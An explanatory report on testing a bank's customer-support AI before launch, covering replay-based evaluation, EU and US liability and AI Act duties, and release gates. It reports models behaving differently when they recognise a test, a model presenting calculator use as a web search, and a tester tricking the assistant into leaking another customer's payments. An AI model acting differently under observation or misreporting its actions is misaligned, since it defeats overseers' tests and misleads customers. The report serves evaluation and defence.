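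*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a newer model's behaviour changed in the more worrying direction. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely reacted, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and compares the models in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The finding is also more consistent with the other result than it first appears, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured as well as revealing that there was one.

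For most customer service, this is probably the least important reason why tests and real use diverge. The studies look at models under some pressure, such as a restriction that keeps them from finishing a task. A question about a card's annual fee involves no such conflict, and it's hard to see why a model would answer it correctly for a tester and wrongly for a customer. The bank has more reason to worry where the assistant could take a shortcut, such as reporting that it had filed a dispute when the filing had failed, or closing difficult cases early because its instructions reward quick resolutions. If the bank checked these behaviours only on obvious test accounts, such as one belonging to "Test User 7" with a balance of exactly 1,000.00, it couldn't be sure that the results would carry over to real customers.

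Models seem to recognise tests by how artificial they look, so a fairly simple remedy is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.2 classified conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled as evaluations almost all material from traditional tests, 5.4% of real ChatGPT traffic, and 5.1% of tests that OpenAI had made by replaying real conversations.

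### What a well-sampled test establishes

Testing is still useful, even though tests can mislead in many ways. A single run in which the assistant freezes a card it should have cancelled proves that the fault exists, and the bank can correct it before it affects anyone. Only clean results need careful interpretation, and how far they can be trusted depends mostly on the quality of the sample.

The replay experiment shows how informative a good sample can be. OpenAI took recent conversations from people who allow such use of their data, removed identifying details, cut off the old model's last reply and had the new model write its own. It then counted the undesirable replies. For GPT-5.4, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before the release and compared them with the rates observed afterwards. It also reconstructed predictions for earlier models, analysing about 1.3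 million conversations in all. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction was about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

For behaviours whose frequency changed markedly with the new model, these predictions were considerably better than those from OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. This makes sense because difficult prompts show whether a model can fail, but not how often customers will write them. The replays would also have revealed the one new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI found in the period, where GPT-5.1 used a web browsing tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search.

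The results come from the company that developed the method and the models, and some of the errors were about tenfold. More of the error, especially in the worst cases, came from imperfect imitation of the live system than from changes in what people asked. This is encouraging for a deployer because better engineering can improve the imitation, but it is also the part for which the bank would depend most on its vendor. A replayed conversation must not freeze anyone's real card, so somebody has to simulate the tools. OpenAI used another language model to do this for its programming agents. A classifier could easily tell the first simulations from real runs, but it did hardly better than chance once OpenAI had given the simulating model access to the relevant files and to records of earlier tool calls.

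The bank also lacks OpenAI's supply of earlier conversations with an AI system, at least before its first launch. The nearest substitute is its archive of chats between customers and staff, with the personal details removed. People may write differently to a machine than to a person, so the match would be imperfect, but it can still be useful. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, instead of its own recent traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. OpenAI replaced only one reply in each conversation, so a replay shows what the assistant would have said at that point but not how the customer would have reacted, and this matters in cases like the lost card.

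Suppose the bank replays 3,000 randomly chosen chats and careful reviewers find 30 serious errors. The estimated failure rate is 1%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.36 percentage points either way. If the archive resembles future use, the bank can expect roughly 390 to 810 serious errors a week. That estimate is precise enough for the bank to decide whether the assistant is good enough to launch and how many staff it would need to correct the mistakes. The bank can also use a sample this size to compare two versions, particularly if both handle the same 3,000 chats.

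Even very large samples can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its own sample to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the bank's assistant sent five messages per conversation, failures at that rate would still happen once or twice a week. The bank's own 3,000 replays would be far less sensitive. For failures that are both rare and very harmful, such as a transfer to the wrong person's account, testers have to search with hostile and unusual inputs. Lorica also advises putting firm limits outside the model, such as withholding permission to make transfers.

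## What does the law require before launch?

Neither EU law nor US federal law sets a minimum performance standard that a bank's ordinary support assistant must meet before launch. But general law holds the bank responsible for what the assistant tells customers, which gives the bank a reason to test it. Detailed duties before launch apply mainly to systems that can seriously affect people's lives, such as those that decide who gets a loan.

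### An airline and its chatbot

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and claimed in time, but didn't get the refund. In February 2023, after receiving a screenshot of the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

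In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, Canada, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that customers had no reason to trust one page more than another, or to check the chatbot's answer elsewhere on the site.

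Moffatt won under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The case is a weak precedent. Business Law Today concedes that it "is not a court decision", and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also argued its case badly. It relied on a clause in its terms that it never submitted, and told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The conversation predates ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may well have been a scripted program. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt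 v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But the decision's central point, that a company is responsible for its own website, hardly depends on the technology.

The standard of care matters most to a deployer. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but didn't explain how much care would have been enough. A bank that could show 3,000 replayed chats and the corrections it made afterwards could argue that it had taken reasonable care, an argument Air Canada didn't have. The bank might still lose if its assistant contradicted a page on its own website, because that mistake is easy to check for.

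This kind of liability does little about small errors that affect many people. Suppose the bank's charge for a replacement card has risen from €8 to €12, and the assistant quotes the old charge to 600 customers a week for three weeks. Those customers pay €7,200 more in total than they expected, but few people would sue over €4. Most would have ordered the card anyway, so they would struggle to show that relying on the answer cost them anything. Moffatt could show a loss because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare.

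### When software counts as a defective product

EU product liability law doesn't require the customer to prove carelessness, and from 9 December 2026 its new rules expressly cover software. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an AI system is a product even if customers only use it over the internet. A claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

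The bank could count as the manufacturer, since the term includes anyone who has a product designed or presents it under their own name. The vendor and the developer may also be liable if they supplied a defective component. An injured customer can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, which then settle the shares among themselves. The bank's terms and conditions cannot limit this liability towards the customer.

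However, the directive compensates only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover lost money unless the loss results from such damage. Moffatt's claim would therefore fail under the directive, as would most claims over the bank's assistant.

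The directive also states that information is not a product, giving media files and e-books as examples. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's false answer is information or a malfunction of the software that produced it. The second reading seems stronger because the software generates the answer while it runs, whereas an e-book only stores what somebody wrote. The question will rarely matter for a bank, but it could decide a case in which a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose.

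Where the directive does apply, a manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't defend itself by showing that it never checked what its system was doing.

Poor records can also count against the company. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product lacks logging functions that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, without explaining how the AI system works. The company may rebut each of these presumptions, but it would usually need the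 traces to do so, so a bank whose vendor deleted them after 30 days would struggle.

Under the directive, manufacturers normally aren't liable for defects that arise after a product goes on the market, but they can't use this defence for defects caused by software or updates within their control. Updates from another company count as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer has authorised or consented to them. A vendor that requests a model by its alias has arguably consented in advance to whatever version the developer puts behind it. The directive doesn't mention aliases, so this reading is untested.

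The new rules apply only to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which cites a correction to the original text. An assistant launched in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive until someone substantially modifies the assistant, which can happen through a software update.

EU directives take effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting theirs. Twelve other states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany was among the twelve, and its draft was due to take effect on 9 December, according to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*. In a country that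 misses the deadline, a customer generally can't sue a company under the directive itself.

The national laws will also differ. The law firm Covington (2025), in an overview updated in August 2026, reports that Finland's draft leaves out the defence based on undiscoverable defects. Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from information it already has, while Finland's limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented. If three companies hold an assistant's records, compiling them may be most of the work of complying with an order.

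The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies supply one system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over reviving such rules. A Green member argued for treating AI like other goods: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". For now, EU customers who lose money because of a chatbot's mistake depend mostly on national contract and negligence law.

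### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

The EU AI Act regulates systems according to their use. It bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, and requires disclosure that certain other systems are AI. An ordinary support assistant falls into the last group. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required that people be told at the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

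This duty falls on the provider, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The bank is the provider if it has the assistant built and launches it under its own name, while the vendor is the provider if the bank uses the vendor's product under the vendor's brand. The contract should specify who writes the notice, because violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

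The Commission's July guidelines on Article 50 aren't binding, but they are more specific than the Act. According to DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), they treat AI as "obvious" only if there is almost no doubt. A chatbot on a consumer helpdesk doesn't qualify, because customers may think a person is replying. Calling the system an "assistant" isn't enough, nor is a sentence in the terms and conditions or a general banner stating that the website uses AI. If a customer asks whether she is talking to a machine, the system has to answer truthfully.

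A single notice may not be enough where a system gives financial advice, and the guidelines suggest periodic reminders for such cases. The bank has told its assistant not to give investment advice, but a customer may still ask which debt to repay first. The bank's tests should therefore check what the assistant says about itself midway through a long conversation as well as in its greeting.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The bank can hardly add such marks itself, so it needs the vendor to explain which technique the product uses and whether the marks are still present in the text the customer sees.

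Finally, providers and deployers have to help their staff understand AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The earlier duty had applied since February 2025, so the amendment weakened a rule already in force, although an information site's *Digital Omnibus on AI* maintains that it rolled back no such rules.

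None of these duties requires the assistant's answers to be correct. An assistant that tells customers it is AI complies with Article 50 even if it then freezes a card it should have cancelled.

### When the bank's system becomes high-risk

The Act lists many of its high-risk uses in an annex, Annex III. Point 5(b) covers credit scoring and point 5(c) covers life and health insurance, as Compliance Kit's *FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* summarises. The bank's possible uses of AI would fall into these classes:

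| Use | Class under the Act | Main duty before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use AI to draft replies, then check and send them | No direct contact between AI and customer | Staff training |
| Assistant answers questions and freezes cards | Transparency | Tell customers that it is AI |
| System flags payments that may be fraudulent | Exempt from the credit-scoring category | Staff training |
| Voice assistant infers stress from a caller's tone | High-risk, and transparency | High-risk duties, and telling callers |
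| System scores loan applicants | High-risk | High-risk duties and a fundamental-rights assessment |
| System prices life or health insurance | High-risk | High-risk duties and a fundamental-rights assessment |
| System prices home insurance | Not on the list | Staff training |

A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, but customers also use systems for other things. Suppose a customer asks the support assistant whether she would get a €20,000 loan, and it looks at her account and replies that she probably wouldn't. The bank never intended the assistant to assess credit, so a single reply like this probably doesn't make it a high-risk system. But the customer may give up on a loan she would have received. If the bank then instructs the assistant to estimate applicants' chances, the bank changes the intended purpose. The assistant would probably become high-risk, and the bank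 would take on the provider's duties even if the vendor was the provider before.

Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout each system's life, document how it works, and build in logging and human oversight. Before launch, they also have to test it against measures and probability thresholds that they have set in advance to suit its purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to a legal pass mark, but the provider chooses the number. For credit scoring, the provider also certifies its own compliance. A bank could set a lenient threshold and meet it, and the figure might go unquestioned by anyone outside the bank until a regulator asked for the documents.

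Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment (text in Springlex, *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, 2024). The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for most high-risk systems on the list. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city hall whose chatbot only gives opening hours doesn't need an assessment, because the chatbot isn't high-risk.

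Before first using its credit-scoring system, the bank would have to describe which process it will use the system in, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the system will affect. It would also have to set out the likely harms to those groups, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then have to send the results to the national regulator.

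The assessment can expose gaps. A bank that has to describe how rejected applicants can complain, for example, may discover that they have no way to do so. But Article 27 requires descriptions and judgments, and a bank could complete the assessment without running the system. Such an assessment would probably miss the fault in the lost-card conversations, because the procedure itself looks sound.

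EU data protection law already requires banks to do a similar impact assessment when their use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. According to activeMind.legal, this assessment can cover part of what Article 27 requires, but the bank has to add the missing points on fundamental rights. The ordinary support assistant may well need the data protection assessment too, since it handles customers' financial details on a large scale.

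### Why the high-risk duties start later

The duties for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before that date. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July and its entry into force as 27 July. A deployer in the EU now faces this calendar:

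| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure that a customer is dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking, for systems already on the market before August |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, where national law is in place |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

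The reasons given in the regulation for the delay are practical. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and procedures for checking compliance, and this made the burden on companies heavier than lawmakers had expected. That is a fair reason to delay the testing duties. Without a standard, each bank would have to decide for itself what error threshold is appropriate for a credit model, and could learn years later that its regulator disagreed.

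The argument for delay is much weaker for Article 27. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to describe whom its credit model affects and how they can complain, yet the delay covers this duty too. People who apply for loans in the extra sixteen months will go without the safeguards they were due under the Act, although lawmakers say they aim to simplify the rules without lowering protection. Existing consumer, banking and data protection law will still give these applicants some protection.

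The delay also gives companies a reason to launch before the duties begin. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, until their design changes significantly. A private bank could therefore avoid or postpone much of the work by launching its credit model in November 2027 instead of January 2028. The exemption would also discourage the bank from adopting a better design later.

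The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies will have the same complaint in 2027, and lawmakers will have to choose between delaying the duties a second time and enforcing them without standards.

### What the United States asks of its own agencies

The United States has no federal law for companies like the AI Act. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024. It required deployers of AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about loans, jobs, housing or insurance to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments. In August 2025, legislators moved the start of these duties from February to June 2026. As in Europe, guidance written for the original date can mislead a company planning a launch.

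The federal government has set more detailed rules for itself. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services. An assistant that decides whether a citizen qualifies for a benefit would normally count, but one that only explains how to find the application form probably wouldn't.

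Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect the results expected in real use and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. It must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data and possible harms. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, make sure people can intervene, and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and must stop using high-impact systems that don't meet them.

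M-25-21 addresses the bank's kind of problem by requiring an agency that can't inspect a vendor's model or data to test the system by other means. The agency can send the system questions and examine the replies, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The first method is more trustworthy, because a vendor that knows the test data can prepare for it. The AI Act places the main duty to test a high-risk system before launch on its provider, whereas M-25-21 places it on the organisation that will use the system, which knows its own customers and policies better than a vendor does.

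Agencies can avoid the memorandum's requirements more easily than those of a law. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical work, but must justify the waiver in writing and report it. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions, even though they can affect real people. The memorandum also imposes no fines and gives citizens no new right to sue, so its effect depends largely on whether agencies are willing to enforce it against their own projects.

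## What should a review before launch examine, and when should it stop the launch?

Since the law sets no minimum accuracy for an ordinary support assistant, the deployer has to decide what is good enough. It can do this with a release gate, a point at which a launch or update goes ahead only if the system meets conditions the deployer wrote down beforehand. A review counts as a release gate only if it can stop the launch, regardless of how much documentation it produces.

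The fictional bank's pre-launch review has eight steps. Each should leave evidence that an outsider could check, but each can be reduced to filling in a form.

| Step | Evidence to demand | Sign that it is only paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Record the system and its uses | Purpose, model version, documents, tools, and an approved note on its legal class | The record describes the product brochure, not the bank's set-up |
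| Rank the possible harms | A ranking by severity and likelihood, made with the complaints team | Every project has the same ranking |
| Question the developer and vendor | Written answers about versions, filters and known faults, and a sample trace | A certificate or a model's benchmark score replaces the answers |
| Test against written thresholds | Pass marks dated before the first test, with results for each harm | One average score, or pass marks that changed after the results |
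| Attack the system | A list of all attempts, by people who didn't build the system | "No successful attacks", with no number of attempts |
| Check the traces and the off switch | A reconstructed test conversation and a timed shutdown | A policy stating that both exist |
| Name who decides | One person with the power to refuse, and written reasons | The person who promised the launch date also approves it |
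| Release to a small share of customers | Written conditions for expanding and for stopping | The date of the full launch is already public |

The bank should question the vendor before it signs the contract, because it loses most of its bargaining power afterwards. It should also rank the harms before anyone writes a test, or the testers will probably measure whatever is easiest to count.

### What the system does and whom it could hurt

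Many organisations get stuck at the first step, listing the AI systems they use. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma, a consultant, describes asking a room of managers to name every system. They list three or four, then the human resources team mentions a screening tool in a pilot and the lawyers mention one that sorts contracts. The account rests on about a dozen of Sharma's own assessments, and he sells such work, but a list takes very little effort to make. He also warns that "It is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis.

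The most practical guide to ranking harms is the voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. The kit recommends rating each risk by severity and likelihood. Severity rises if the system faces the public, reaches vulnerable people or connects to other systems. Likelihood rises if it acts without human approval, accepts open questions, handles complex tasks or produces more output than staff can review. The bank's assistant has all of these features.

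The bank's complaints team could then rank three harms. A wrong fee will happen fairly often, but it costs the customer a few euros and the bank can refund it. A leak of another customer's data should be rare, but nobody can undo it. A failed hand-over, in which a customer who needs a person doesn't reach one, varies most in severity, from a complaint that can wait until the customer phones the next day to an emergency in which savings are leaving the account.

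### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

A vendor may answer the bank's questions by sending a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. These systems are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage AI. To certify a vendor, an auditor checks that the vendor has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, corrects problems and follows its own procedures.

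The certificate doesn't cover how a particular assistant behaves. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and the auditor doesn't test whether the assistant cancels the right card. A vendor could follow the certified procedures and still sell an assistant that mishandles one in ten lost-card conversations.

The certificate still has some value, since a certified vendor probably keeps a record of changes and has a process for incidents. The bank should ask which products and offices the certificate covers, then request the latest test report those procedures produced for this assistant. As Sharma points out, a vendor's certificates can't replace the deployer's own evidence of what happens in its operation.

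### Five contract terms

Five contract terms decide how much the bank can see and control after launch. A large bank can negotiate all of them, while a small deployer, such as a furniture shop with one website, mostly has to choose between standard contracts. Vendors rarely publish what they concede in negotiations, so the last column is an estimate.

| Term | What to ask for | What a small deployer can probably get |
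|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The vendor names the snapshot and switches only after the deployer has tested the new one | A pinned version, if it picks a product that offers the setting, but no say over retirement dates |
| Notice of changes | Thirty days' written notice of changes to the model, prompt, search or filters, and same-day notice of emergency fixes | A public changelog or an email, often after the change |
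| Access to logs | Full traces, kept for at least as long as customers can complain | An export of conversations and tool calls, seldom the vendor's prompt |
| Incident notice | A warning within a day of any fault that may have affected its customers | Notice of data breaches, seldom of wrong answers |
| Right to test | Permission to send test questions, use outside testers and replay conversations on dummy accounts | Tests through its own account, if the standard terms don't forbid them |

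EU data protection law requires a vendor that handles personal data for a deployer to report data breaches, but no comparable rule covers an assistant that quotes the wrong price for three weeks.

If the shop can get only one of these terms, it should choose access to logs, which would let it notice unannounced changes and find the customers who received wrong answers. The shop has only 200 conversations a week, so at three minutes each, one person could read them all in ten hours. This would make up for much of the lack of notice about changes. The shop should also avoid a long contract, because its main power over the vendor is the ability to leave.

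### Setting the pass mark before the test

IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing, so that nobody can move them to fit the results. For severe or irreversible harms, it recommends non-negotiable thresholds, which it calls "hard-gates". The hard-gate for illegal content, for example, allows no failures on the test set. IMDA acknowledges that passing then shows only that the team has fixed the cases it knew about.

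Most harms have no natural threshold, so IMDA suggests comparing the product with its previous version, similar products or the people who did the work before. The bank's own staff are probably the best comparison. If they quote a wrong fee in 2% of chats, holding the assistant to 0.1% could leave customers queuing for a worse service. But staff mistakes are scattered, while an assistant can give the same wrong fee to everyone who asks about one card, so the bank needs to check for repeated errors as well as the overall rate.

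Litmus, a service Singapore built for its government agencies, has a tolerant pass mark. It uses 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies, and by default a chatbot passes if 95% of its replies are safe, so it can fail 80 prompts and still pass. The reasoning is that most users are harmless and no system can resist every clever attack. That makes sense for minor failures, such as a rude joke about a minister. For harmful advice, IMDA expects an agency to investigate even a single failure, whatever the overall score.

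IMDA also allows an organisation to lower a threshold after the test if it can justify the change, for example because staff will check the output. This is reasonable in principle, but a team that misses a threshold two days before launch will nearly always find a justification. Someone with no stake in the launch date should approve the change, and the record should show both the original and the lowered threshold.

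### Test results that nobody acts on

Good thresholds don't help if nobody has agreed what happens when the system misses them. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, between February and May 2025. They identified ten activities. Four were ways of judging the product:

- informal trials, or "vibe checks" (12 of the 19 people)
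- feedback from users (17)
- review by experts (15)
- automated tests (13)

Another three concerned evaluation design, such as choosing what to measure. The last three were organisational, and included persuading colleagues that evaluation deserved time and money.

Of the 19, 17 had trouble turning results into improvements. One asked what the team would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness (how closely answers follow the retrieved documents). The best reply was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another said that when evaluators report a problem late in a project, the response is "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

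Van der Maden and colleagues explain this mainly as a problem of diagnosis, because the team can't tell from a low score alone which component to change. They recommend planning the evaluation alongside the product, keeping a shared log of what testers notice, and changing one thing at a time. The team would write down each component's most likely failure, how to detect it and what to adjust.

These remedies help a team repair its product, but a review can stop a launch without them. The bank can keep the assistant away from customers without knowing why it leaks data. The people who wouldn't say whether they would withdraw their product lacked a decision rule, and a better diagnosis wouldn't have given them one. A threshold should therefore specify what happens when it is crossed and who is responsible, as in "if more than 2% of fee answers are wrong, the head of operational risk refuses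 the launch".

van der Maden and colleagues also defend vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable systems, which teams should support and make more systematic. OpenAI's sycophantic update, which had made some expert testers uneasy, supports them. The interviews can't show how common any of these problems are, because the participants came largely through professional networks and described their own practice. They are also more than a year old, although better models don't by themselves settle who may refuse a launch.

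### What outside testing costs

The best evidence on how much effort testing takes comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which in early 2025 matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model, and checking whether a company followed its procedures didn't count as testing.

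Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Most used a few hundred test cases. By the rule of three, even if the system passes every case, its true failure rate could still be around 1%, so this much work gives only a fairly rough estimate.

Thirteen of the 17 projects had difficulty finding or making suitable test data. Confidentiality, privacy or security concerns restricted the work in five projects, and some testers couldn't freely see the system prompt or even use the application. In four projects, the application didn't record its intermediate steps in enough detail. A contract guaranteeing log access and a right to test would have removed some of these obstacles.

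Changi General Hospital's project shows how such records help locate faults. Its application extracts facts from medical reports and recommends how to follow up each patient. The testers compared the extracted facts with an expert's version, then applied the fixed decision rules in the medical guidelines to those facts. This shows whether a fault lies in the extraction or, when the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, in a later step. The bank could likewise test whether the search finds the cancellation policy before testing what the assistant does with it.

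Changi Airport measured how often its assistant refused questions it should have answered. Attack tests need to be paired with this measurement, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass them all.

The pilot doesn't show that reviews before launch stop bad launches. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them in trial versions or with selected users, and only five served people outside the organisation. The organisers also chose not to see the test results, so nobody can tell from the report how many serious faults the testers found. Singapore has since made the pilot a permanent scheme, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

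A deployer should also check a tester's arithmetic. In a guest article in the pilot's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The number of prompts n has to satisfy

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.0001

which gives n ≈ 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is only 63%.

### GOV.UK Chat's staged launch

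The UK government has published an unusual amount about how it launched GOV.UK Chat, a public chatbot that uses official guidance to answer questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and driving. According to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions in the first public pilot. The agency then changed the system, for example by letting it ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. It tested the new version with 641 users of the government's app, who asked 2,670 questions in four weeks.

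On 26 March 2026 the agency made the chatbot available in the GOV.UK app without publicity, which gave it a sample of ordinary use before a much larger audience arrived. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that by the official launch seven weeks later, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week after the launch, and that they had to opt in to use the chatbot.

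GOV.UK Chat's measured accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The Government Digital Service counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, so many of the other 10% are incomplete rather than false. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including completeness and reliability, and states that each new version aimed to improve at least one without making the others worse. This is a sound rule for updates, but the posts on the pilots and the launch don't give a score below which the agency would have held the chatbot back, so outsiders can't tell whether 90% was a pass mark or just the latest result.

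An average can also hide poor accuracy on one topic. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), LITRG, a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, describes its check of the chatbot. It asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, and the chatbot said no. The tax office generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may face a large bill. LITRG's small sample suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%. The chatbot could still score 90% overall if, for example, a fifth of questions were about tax and it got 70% of those and 95% of the rest right.

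Government Digital Service reports that its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts during the pilots to trick the chatbot into harmful or inappropriate replies, but that count covers only the attempts it recognised. The agency had also arranged for specialists, including AISI, to attack the system before release, which is a harder test than waiting for the public to try.

The chatbot's narrow design probably contributed as much to safety as the testing did. It doesn't give personal advice or look up anyone's records. During the pilots, it also couldn't transfer users to a human adviser, although some wanted one. A bank shouldn't launch a chatbot without that option, because its customers may be in the middle of a fraud when they use it.

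### The bank's decision

The bank sets three conditions for launch before testing starts. Staff quote wrong fees in 2% of fee conversations, and the upper limit of the estimate for the assistant must be below that rate. The assistant must not reveal another customer's data in any of 3,000 attacks. On each of four topics where customers need a person, it must hand over at least 95 of 100 test conversations.

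| Harm | First result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fees | 9 wrong answers in 1,000 | Pass |
| Data leaks | 1 leak in 3,000 attacks | Stop |
| Failed hand-overs, complaints | 2 in 100 | Pass |
| Failed hand-overs, bereavement | 3 in 100 | Pass |
| Failed hand-overs, debt problems | 4 in 100 | Pass |
| Failed hand-overs, suspected fraud | 29 in 100 | Stop |

With nine errors in 1,000, the bank can be 95% confident that the assistant gets no more than about 1.6% of fees wrong. If a tenth of the bank's conversations are about fees, it should expect about 54 wrong answers a week. It decides to honour any fee the assistant quotes too low. At €4 each, that would cost at most €216 a week, so this harm is no reason to delay the launch.

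A data leak stops the launch. A tester claimed to be helping her husband, typed his account number, and received his recent payments, because the assistant's tool would look up any account number the model supplied. The vendor changes the connection so that the bank's systems return only the logged-in customer's data, and 3,000 new attacks then produce no leak.

That clean run alone would not be enough, because up to 0.1% of attacks could still cause a leak. If about 2% of conversations were attacks, similar to the share of questions in GOV.UK Chat's pilots, the bank would face 1,200 attacks a week, and at that limit roughly one a week would cause a leak. The bank therefore relies mainly on the new restriction, which holds whatever the model does, and uses the test attacks to check that the restriction works.

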